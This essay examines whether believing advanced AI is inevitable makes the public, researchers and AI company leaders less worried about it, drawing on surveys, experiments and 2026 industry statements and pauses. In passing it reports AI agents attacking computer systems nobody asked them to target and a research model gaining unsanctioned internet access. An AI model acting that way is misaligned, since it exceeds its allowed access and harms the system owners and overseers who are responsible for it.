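There seems to be little direct evidence that any of these checks makes people less likely to rationalize an expected outcome. Bostrom and Ord infer that if people's considered judgements change after they apply the reversal test, their earlier judgements were biased. This assumes that the test removes bias, but it might also introduce a new one or just make people feel they ought to change their answer.

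The most encouraging evidence is about a related bias. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied people with strong views on the death penalty, who tend to find fault with research that contradicts them. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce this bias. Asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result worked better. That question closely resembles imagining the opposite outcome, but the participants were evaluating research, not adjusting to something they thought was coming.

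A fairly simple direct test would be to repeat the tuition experiment but ask half of the students, before they gave their ratings, to imagine that the opposite change had become certain. If the trustees' estimate then had less effect on those students than on the others, the exercise would have reduced the bias, at least for a few minutes.

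## What the public and AI experts think of AI developments they expect

If people come to like what they expect, they should, other things being equal, think better of the AI developments they consider likely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough check. In this German survey, 1,100 people who resembled the country's population in age, gender and education judged what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements, which ranged from improving our health to destroying humanity, so about 230 people rated each one.

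They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The last question is close to the one Kay and colleagues asked about tuition. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

On average, people leaned towards expecting the developments to happen (+12.7), but saw them as risky (+34.7) and rather negative (−19.7). They rated only 16 of the 71 developments positively on average.

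### Expecting a development without approving of it

The correlation between expectation and value across the 71 developments was .05, or practically zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.18 to .28, so there could be a weak relation, but not one as strong as the .54 that Eiser and Eiser found in 1975.

The correlation was just as weak (.04) when the researchers compared people instead of developments. People who expected more of the developments on their list to happen did not like them more overall. They saw slightly more benefit in them (.14) but also slightly more risk (.21), and the two almost cancel out. Based on the published correlations, someone whose expectations were one standard deviation above average would rate AI about 0.09 standard deviations better because of the extra benefit and about 0.07 worse because of the extra risk.

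Criminal misuse of AI was the clearest example of a development the public expected but didn't approve of. People rated it the second most likely of 71 developments (+67.7), after self-driving cars, but gave it the lowest value (−66.1) and the highest risk (+68.4). They also mostly expected AI to supervise people's private lives (+55.6) and strongly disliked the idea (−50.6).

These ratings show that people can expect something and still hate it. But they may have hated criminal misuse even more if they had thought it unlikely. In a study by Kay and colleagues, students disliked a large tuition rise more when they thought it was unlikely.

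Oddly, people also gave criminal misuse a much worse value than AI destroying humanity (−43.4), which can hardly be their considered opinion. Perhaps they found extinction too far-fetched to imagine, or let its low likelihood soften their answer, although they were asked to assume it had happened. Likelihood may also have affected the risk ratings (+42.3 for destroying humanity), since in everyday use "risk" partly means how probable something is. If so, people would rate a harm as riskier as they came to expect it, which could hide any tendency to rationalize it. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such quick ratings capture gut reactions more than careful thought.

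### How academic experts compare with the public

The same team put the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI and published the comparison in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The figures here come from the preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited the academics through its own contacts and by emailing researchers who had recently published or spoken about AI. Most worked in Germany, and 62 said they had basic knowledge of AI or were well informed, rather than calling themselves experts. As academics, they may differ a good deal from the engineers and executives at leading AI companies.

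| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more and feared less than the public, as we would predict if believing that AI is coming made people less afraid of it. But the experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent of them were men, compared with 48 per cent of the public. Within the public sample, older people saw more risk and less benefit, so age alone could account for part of the gap.

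The experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would improve our health (+69.3, against +19.7), but much less likely that it would destroy humanity (−76.0, against −19.8) or escape human control (−24.2, against +18.1). They may therefore be less afraid because they think outcomes like these won't happen, rather than because they have accepted them. They had certainly not accepted criminal misuse, which they rated both the most likely of the 71 developments (+90.5) and the worst (−92.1).

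Among the experts, expectation and approval did go together. The table gives the correlation of expectation with each of the other ratings.

| | Overall value | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, comparing people | .04 | .14 | .21 |
| Public, comparing developments | .05 | .28 | .15 |
| Experts, comparing people | .39 | .40 | .14 |
| Experts, comparing developments | .27 | .35 | .04 |

Experts who expected more from AI rated it more favourably (a correlation of .39), and this correlation differed significantly from the public's (p < .001). But they did not see less risk in it. If anything, they saw slightly more (a correlation of .14, with an interval from −.04 to .32). This finding about risk matters more than their approval for judging whether belief in AI's arrival dulls concern. These experts seem to have been more enthusiastic because they saw more benefits, while their estimates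 of the danger were about the same as other experts'.

People can also see a risk but give it little weight. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts do this, because risk counted about half as much towards experts' overall ratings of AI as towards the public's (weights of −0.20 and −0.36). However, when they compared developments instead of people, risk counted almost equally in both groups (−0.48 and −0.50), so it isn't clear that experts discount risk when they judge a particular use of AI.

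### What these correlations can't show

The experts' correlation of .39 could come from rationalization, wishful thinking or a common cause, such as general enthusiasm for technology. The experts may also be working on the developments they like, and so have good reason to expect them. Chance could also have raised the correlation slightly, because each expert rated a different set of 15 developments, and someone who happened to get likely and appealing ones would score high on both.

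The public's correlation of almost zero is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on which developments the researchers chose. If people liked a development 2 points more for every 10 points more they expected it, but the likelier developments on the list happened to be 2 points worse on their merits for every 10, the two effects would cancel out and the correlation would be zero. Brauner and colleagues warn that their selection of topics could have produced misleading patterns. If the list had included more medical advances and fewer kinds of surveillance, the same people's ratings might have shown a clearly positive correlation. Brauner told Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, that the choice of topics or a specifically German anxiety might also explain why the ratings were so negative.

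Comparing how the two groups saw the same development partly avoids this problem, since its merits are the same whoever is judging it. Subtracting the public's average rating from the experts' gives a gap in expectation and a gap in value for each of the 71 developments. Calculated from the published averages, these two gaps have a correlation of about .42. Where experts expected a development more than the public did, they usually liked it more too. For example, experts thought it more likely that AI would make society more sustainable (+32.3, against −3.2 for the public), and they liked the idea far more (+66.7, against +8.3).

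But this relation almost disappears for unwelcome developments, which are the ones that matter for the sweet lemon effect. Among the 25 developments that both groups rated −20 or below, the correlation between the gaps is only .06. The experts were much more likely than the public to expect that AI would favour certain groups of people (+66.7, against +13.0), yet they also disliked it more (−59.4, against −32.5).

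This test is rough because only about 25 experts rated each development, and looking only at the disliked ones narrows the range of ratings, which can hide a relation. Experts may also dislike some harms more than the public does because they understand them better. Still, these figures show no sign that experts think better of the harms they expect.

### Telling people that AI will replace workers sooner

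Experiments can do better than surveys by changing what people expect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one with 2,440 American adults, which they published in *The Journal of Politics*. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they wanted to find out how messages about the timing of AI affect people's views on automation and on policies to deal with the unemployment it might cause.

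UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

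Overall, the people who read a date were slightly more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but when each date was considered separately, only those who read 2060 were significantly more worried about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a date less than two years away. This doesn't establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because two groups can be similar even if only one differs significantly from the control group. Support for the policies hardly changed in any group.

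If people had begun to rationalize automation because it seemed close, we might expect the 2026 group to have been less worried than the control group. The reported results show no sign of that. But the experiment was not designed to test rationalization. It measured worry and support for policies, not how good or bad people thought automation would be.

Giving people an earlier date is also different from telling them that something is inevitable, because a date doesn't show whether anyone could prevent it. Someone who reads that AI will take her job in 2026 may think it's too late to do anything, or she may conclude that the government must act this year. If she reads 2060 instead, she may think there is plenty of time to stop it, or that it will surely have happened by then. None of the three groups read that the forecast would come true whatever people did.

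Belief in an unwelcome AI development can also affect whether people take part in decisions about it. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research from Vienna and Munich in which seeing AI as a replacement for human labour made people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to join political debates about future technology. These researchers, too, studied belief in a harm, not belief that it was inevitable. But their result resembles fatalism more than rationalization, because people withdrew from the debate without becoming happier about how things were going.

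### Resignation among students and working adults

People have talked about inevitability more directly in interviews and workshops. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) describes "AI resignation", a feeling of having little power over a future in which AI seems both overwhelming and inevitable, among German students aged 15 to 18 in school workshops in 2024 and 2025. One eleventh-grader had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, thinking AI would probably be able to do the job soon.

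Many of these students were enthusiastic about AI, but their enthusiasm doesn't seem to be rationalization. They liked tools such as ChatGPT because these made schoolwork easier, and they worried about them for the same reason. One said, "I think we're all just getting dumber." Others had tried to limit their screen time with app locks but then switched the locks off. Siebold and colleagues argue that such failures teach students that resistance is useless, and that students tend to blame themselves rather than the companies that designed the apps.

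Siebold and colleagues also argue that resignation helps make AI inevitable. If people keep using systems they distrust and stop imagining alternatives, companies face less opposition, and their claim that nobody can stop AI becomes closer to true. This is plausible, and something similar happened in the groups that Falk and colleagues studied. But Siebold and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they report no test of whether resigned students oppose AI less than others do.

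It also doesn't report how many students felt resigned. The workshops covered subjects such as data protection and narratives about AI, which may have encouraged students to talk about feeling powerless. The student who was reconsidering architecture may not have been resigned. If they were right about what AI will soon be able to do, choosing another career could be sensible planning.

For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 adults from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. They expected participants to deny the risks of AI. A few played them down, but more often participants acknowledged dangers to jobs and privacy and set them aside, because they saw AI's rise as inevitable and felt unable to influence it. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" Meier and colleagues call this attitude reluctant acceptance.

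Participants also answered a questionnaire three times: at the start, after reading about an imaginary AI disaster, and after reading a related newspaper headline. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Statement | At the start | After the disaster | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
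| Companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

The changes in participants' answers are weak evidence, because everyone read about a disaster and there was no control group. Participants may also have noticed what the researchers were interested in. Their answers from before they read anything alarming are more revealing. They already saw serious risks to privacy and strongly supported regulation, although many apparently felt powerless. They may have thought that a government could do a great deal even though they could do nothing as individuals.

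These studies are useful mainly because they show that some people call AI inevitable and still fear it, so the belief doesn't always remove concern. But we can't estimate how common this is from 13 people chosen for convenience. Meier and colleagues also did not link what each person said to that person's ratings, so we can't check whether those who called AI inevitable saw less risk than the others. Even if they had, we couldn't learn from an interview how worried someone would be if she thought people could still stop AI.

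### How to test belief in inevitability directly

None of these studies changed whether people believed AI was inevitable and then measured the effect. The surveys measured what people expected, Menon and Zhang varied a date, and the interviewers recorded what people already believed. The evidence on AI is therefore less direct than the evidence on traffic laws, where Laurin and colleagues at least varied whether a law was certain to take effect.

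An experiment could fill this gap by giving everyone the same forecast and varying only what they read about whether the outcome could be changed. For example, all participants might read that AI has a 90 per cent chance of replacing most office workers by 2035. One group would also read that an agreement among a few governments could still prevent this, and a second group that no such agreement could work. A third group would read only the forecast. The researchers would then ask separately how good or bad the change would be, how likely and how severe particular harms were, and what participants would be willing to do about those harms.

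Researchers would also need to ask whether participants believed what they had read. Kay and colleagues' students only partly adopted the trustees' estimates, and people have probably heard far more about AI than those students had about tuition. The effects could also be small. Hayes and Clerk's essay calling COVID-19 unstoppable increased fatalism by only 0.17 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Menon and Zhang's four groups would each have been slightly larger than that if participants were divided equally.

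## Whether belief in inevitability dulls concern among AI builders

The argument that AI builders worry less about advanced AI because they think it is coming anyway has four premises:

1. Many AI builders believe that advanced AI is inevitable.
2. They are in the kind of situation in which people rationalize what they expect.
3. The belief therefore makes them judge AI better, or its risks smaller.
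4. This changes what they build, or how carefully they build it.

Doubts about the four premises compound. Someone who thinks the first is 70 per cent likely to be true, and each later one 70 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at 24 per cent.

### What AI builders mean by "inevitable"

The best evidence that AI builders believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means a system that can do most tasks at least as well as people. It also gave no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*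 (2025) points out, so a researcher could agree whether she expected AGI next year or in 300 years.

Most of these researchers were not AI builders in the sense meant here, since 77 per cent worked in universities or research organizations. Only about 5 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2024, so the share who think AGI is inevitable may now be quite different.

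Statements by individual builders can't show how common the belief is, but they give a better idea of what builders mean by it. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, said he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse AI. According to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This is the replacement excuse, and it implies only that his own refusal would have made no difference, so governments might still have been able to stop the research.

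*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by the start-up Mechanize, claims that physical constraints and economic forces have already fixed the course of civilization, and compares humanity to a roaring stream flowing into a valley. This is perceived inevitability in the strict sense, because it means humanity can't choose a different course.

Elon Musk made a remark in July 2025 that sounds more like rationalization. At the launch of a new model by his company xAI, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025). He did not say in this remark that AI was inevitable or that a bad outcome would be any less bad. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, notes that Musk had signed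 a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that people from the technology industry often described AI's development as unavoidable, and that senators took up the idea. Her examples differ in meaning. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can obtain AI algorithms and software. That may be true of existing systems, but governments could still limit future ones. When Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", he was predicting what people would choose to do, and as a senator he had some power to change it.

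Leach also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, although she acknowledges that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. She chose quotations she considered representative and does not report how many witnesses made such claims. She points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict regulation would hold it back. A witness who believed regulation could hold AI back could hardly have believed it was literally unstoppable.

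In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every democratic country stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. But he called the belief that disaster is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and he thought humanity had good odds of overcoming the risks if it acted carefully.

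In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, say that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao added that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signatories doubt that one company can do much alone, but evidently think that collective action might work.

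Many AI researchers believe that AGI will arrive at some point, and some builders believe that refusing to build it themselves would not prevent it. There is much less evidence that most builders think nobody could stop or slow it.

### How builders differ from voters and students

The second premise is that builders are in a situation where people tend to rationalize. They have a large stake in the outcome, which Kay, Jimenez and Jost thought was necessary for rationalization. But there is some evidence that people adjust to an outcome in advance only when it seems almost certain, and even builders who expect advanced AI soon may not be that sure. In January 2026 Amodei saw a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one or two years and a "very strong chance" that it would within the next few.

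Builders also chose their work and influence how AI turns out, so they have something to justify, whereas the students in the tuition experiment had no part in setting their fees. An engineer might play down the danger of a system she helped build, much as students rated a dull task more highly after being paid a dollar to lie about it. But she would be doing so because of her own part in the project, and she might do it just as much if she thought governments could easily stop AI.

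Believing that AI is inevitable might even make an engineer more willing to admit the danger. If she thinks that her work could kill many people, and that it would not happen without people like her, she has a strong reason to leave her job or change one of those beliefs. If she tells herself that someone else would do the work anyway, she can keep her job and still think that it is dangerous. Hinton gave this excuse while warning the public about AI, so a person can use it and still acknowledge the risk. No experiment seems to have tested whether the excuse makes people more candid about a risk, but if it does, the opposite of the third premise is true.

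Having influence may also keep builders looking for problems. Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of a print when they could no longer exchange it, but an AI system still in training is more like a print that can be exchanged. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. A builder who agrees has a practical reason to find dangers, since she may be able to fix them.

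It is also likely that few AI builders feel trapped in their jobs, unlike the employees who reported fewer failings at their organizations after hearing that jobs were scarce. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. People with several offers can leave a job more easily than most workers can.

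Finally, many people who work on AI want it to succeed. Of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9 per cent thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew. The tuition experiment suggests that people like a welcome outcome more as it becomes more likely, so these researchers could still be rationalizing. But their rationalization would be hard to distinguish from excitement about something they wanted from the start.

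### Do researchers who think AGI inevitable fear it less?

The experiments on rationalization mostly measured how desirable people found an outcome, not how likely they thought serious harm was. Builders who responded the same way might therefore become more enthusiastic about AI without fearing a catastrophe any less.

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. But when asked what worried them most about AI, 5 per cent of them mentioned existential risk or keeping AI under control and in line with human values, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think AGI inevitable. If the people who answered this question were typical of the whole sample, those percentages represent about 95 and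 9 researchers respectively.

The difference does not establish that believing in inevitability makes people more worried, partly because researchers were asked only for their main worry. Ten per cent of those who did not think AGI inevitable named exaggerated claims about AI, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. Someone whose main worry is hype might still be quite worried about a catastrophe.

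Second, people who doubt that AGI will ever exist have little reason to fear it. A person's estimate of the danger from AGI should be

chance of catastrophe = chance that AGI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose one researcher thinks AGI is 90 per cent likely to arrive and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate of the risk is 4.5 per cent. A colleague who puts those two figures at 20 and 10 per cent has an overall estimate of 2 per cent. The first researcher is more worried overall, although she thinks AGI would be half as dangerous if it arrived. If she had lowered her estimate of that danger from 10 to 5 per cent because she came to see AGI as inevitable, a survey of people's main worries would not reveal the change. Those running the survey would need to ask how dangerous people think AGI would be if it arrived.

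In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to this by asking 111 AI experts about specific beliefs. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
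| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most convinced that existing methods could produce AGI, and they were also by far the most worried. If expecting AGI usually made people complacent, we would expect them to be the least worried. But people who were already worried may have become safety researchers for that reason, and most of those in the survey came from a single fellowship programme. Field also did not ask whether anyone could stop AGI.

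Only 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry seem to have given these answers, since every average is a multiple of 1/7 for the first group and 1/14 for the second. With groups this small, the gap between industry and academics on whether people overstate the risks (3.57 against 3.27) could easily be due to chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues had many more respondents from industry, and found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. This fits the third premise, but also several other explanations, such as firms attracting optimists. Researchers in firms were not significantly more or less likely than others to say that most people don't understand the potential risks.

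Opposition to a pause is also weak evidence of belief in inevitability. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 70 per cent in the same survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. If everyone answered both questions, at least 46 per cent opposed a pause while doubting that scaling, the main approach to AGI, would work.

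Some builders who expect the most from AI have said openly that it frightens them. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "inherently very scary" that something complex, which nobody could fully explain or predict, was happening inside AI systems. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that avoiding catastrophic harms from AGI would take "much, much better coordination". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) describes an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked whether some internal models are too dangerous to release.

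Worried builders have more reason to speak up, so these statements don't show that most builders are worried. Some critics also doubt that company leaders' warnings are sincere. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He said they tell the public that the genie is out of the bottle and that only they can control it. He offered no evidence about what any particular executive believes, but he is right that warnings can be useful to a company, so they are not a very reliable measure of how afraid its leaders are.

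### What AI companies did in 2026

The fourth premise is about how AI builders act. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and hoped only to slow it slightly, mainly by denying authoritarian countries the chips they need. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

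In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better from theft. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI slowed down too. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its training for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late November, The Next Web reported that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before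 passing each limit.

These decisions are good evidence that the leaders of two major AI companies think it may be possible to slow some things down. They are weaker evidence about whether these leaders see advanced AI as inevitable, because someone can believe a flood is certain and still work to delay it until the town has finished its barrier.

The delays were also short. Amodei points out that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research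 as soon as possible and governments to try to negotiate such an agreement.

It is hard to know what these companies would have done if their leaders had thought AI could be stopped. The belief might have its greatest effect by keeping leaders from considering a complete halt, in which case several short pauses would be weak evidence about its influence. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who had rationalized would be likely to say both, since people tend to think less of what they can't have. But so would someone with good reasons for each, and Amodei gives separate reasons for thinking a halt undesirable. He believes that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely.

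Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if this complaint is fair, the weakness of Amodei's argument does not show how he came to hold the belief.

Competition makes conduct even harder to interpret. Suppose two companies release models at the same speed. One company's leaders have stopped worrying, while the other's are terrified but think a rival would release something worse if they waited. Their behaviour might look the same, at least until someone offered them an agreement that also bound their rivals, which the worried leaders should be much keener to sign.

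Belief in inevitability can also affect what gets built without making anyone less afraid. At one hearing that Leach studied, Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. At another, Altman told senators that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. Leach argues that both men still failed to consider slowing development, in Blumenthal's case because he did not think a slowdown would happen. If she is right about him, the belief made him less ready to act but no less afraid, which is closer to fatalism than to rationalization.

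### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, a dispute began over whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view.

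If people had rationalized a handover to AI that they thought was coming, we would expect them to believe both that it will happen and that it should. But they may have reached the two beliefs in the opposite order. If AI really does make better decisions than people, then people should perhaps let it make some of them, and probably will. Someone confident in AI's abilities could therefore reach both conclusions without either distorting the other.

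Supporters also have reasons that do not depend on whether a handover is inevitable. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to use it would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. Because this argument depends on how well AI performs, supporters who sincerely hold it would oppose self-driving cars that crashed more often than people do, even if the cars were sure to take over. Someone who was only rationalizing would still find reasons to welcome them.

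The comparison with cars supports some decisions better than others. A city that regrets allowing self-driving cars can ban them again, and it can count crashes to decide whether it should. A society that let AI govern it might not be able to reverse that decision, and people disagree much more about what good government is than about whether a car has crashed.

Castro reports that Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and called it "absurd" to suggest that he believed this. An Axios spokesperson replied that the outlet stood by its reporting. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that handing government over to AI would be "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had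 mixed views. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit this distinction. According to Mills, he said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Someone can, without contradiction, want AI to fly a plane but not to choose a president. The distinction may be harder to draw for decisions in between, such as how to distribute money in an economy that AI largely runs.

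People can expect a handover without approving of it. In the dispute, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good". If many of those who expect it still think it would be bad, expecting it does not reliably make people like it. To test this further, someone would have to ask employees separate questions about how likely a handover is, how good it would be, and what would change their minds. The checks for rationalization, such as whether a person's reasons came before the outcome seemed likely, would be more useful here than a report of what some employees think.

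The public statements in this dispute are also not a neutral record of what AI leaders believe. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both spoke up for keeping people in control. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All three men hold senior roles at companies that compete for customers and for politicians' goodwill, so their statements about human control can be both sincere and commercially useful.

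### Other explanations for builders' attitudes

Even if AI builders turned out to be less worried than other people with the same knowledge, belief in inevitability would be only one possible cause. The table lists four other explanations for their attitudes, with a prediction from each.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Belief in inevitability dulls concern | Builders worry less after coming to think AI unstoppable, and more if they learn of a realistic way to stop it |
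| Optimists choose the job | New recruits are already less worried than other researchers when they start |
| Financial interest | Builders with more money at stake worry less, whether or not they think AI inevitable |
| Wanting to build AI makes it seem inevitable | Enthusiasm comes first, and belief in inevitability follows |
| Careful developers should take part | Builders stay worried, put effort into safety, and support rules that bind their own company |

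Optimists are probably somewhat more likely to become AI builders, since people who think AI will kill everyone are less likely to apply. But concern can also draw people in. Amodei writes that he entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would help cure diseases, quickly realized that it would also be dangerous, and was working on its risks by 2016. Researchers could measure how much self-selection matters by surveying people when they accept a job at an AI company and again a year or two later. If recruits were already unconcerned when they accepted, working there did not cause their lack of concern.

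O'Donovan and colleagues found slight evidence against the simplest financial explanation for why people in industry might play down the risks. Of the researchers in industry, 43 per cent said that companies should need explicit permission from creators to train AI on their text or images, compared with 47 per cent of those in academic roles, and the difference was not significant. Requiring permission would cost AI companies a great deal, so the industry researchers who supported it went against their employers' interests, though they might be less willing to support a rule that could end their own jobs.

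People may also first want to build AI and then decide that it is inevitable. Field found that experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). Perhaps wanting AGI made it seem easier to control, or thinking it easy to control made people want it. The link between wanting AI developed quickly and thinking AGI inevitable could likewise run in either direction.

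When people asked Hinton why he worked on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atomic bomb, by saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. This reason had nothing to do with inevitability, and according to McNicoll, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he no longer gives it. A scientist can be drawn to a problem because it is interesting and also believe, correctly, that others will solve it if she doesn't. To find out whether the interest tends to produce the belief, researchers would have to ask the same people about both over several years.

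The last explanation is that builders sincerely think careful developers should take part. If others are going to build advanced AI anyway, a company with better safeguards might reduce the total risk by joining them. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do this partly by encouraging what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits and customers want them. On this view, believing AI is inevitable gives builders a reason to work on its dangers and could increase their concern.

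The argument can be wrong even if its supporters are sincere. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Suppose a careful company's safeguards would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15, but the competition it adds leaves everyone less time for safety research, which raises the risk by 7 percentage points. The overall risk would rise to 22 per cent even though the company had done everything it promised.

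A builder who takes part for this reason should want to know whether she is making things safer, and should be willing to leave if she isn't. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Such a commitment would be easier to trust if a company decided, before it had another model to release, what evidence would change its mind.
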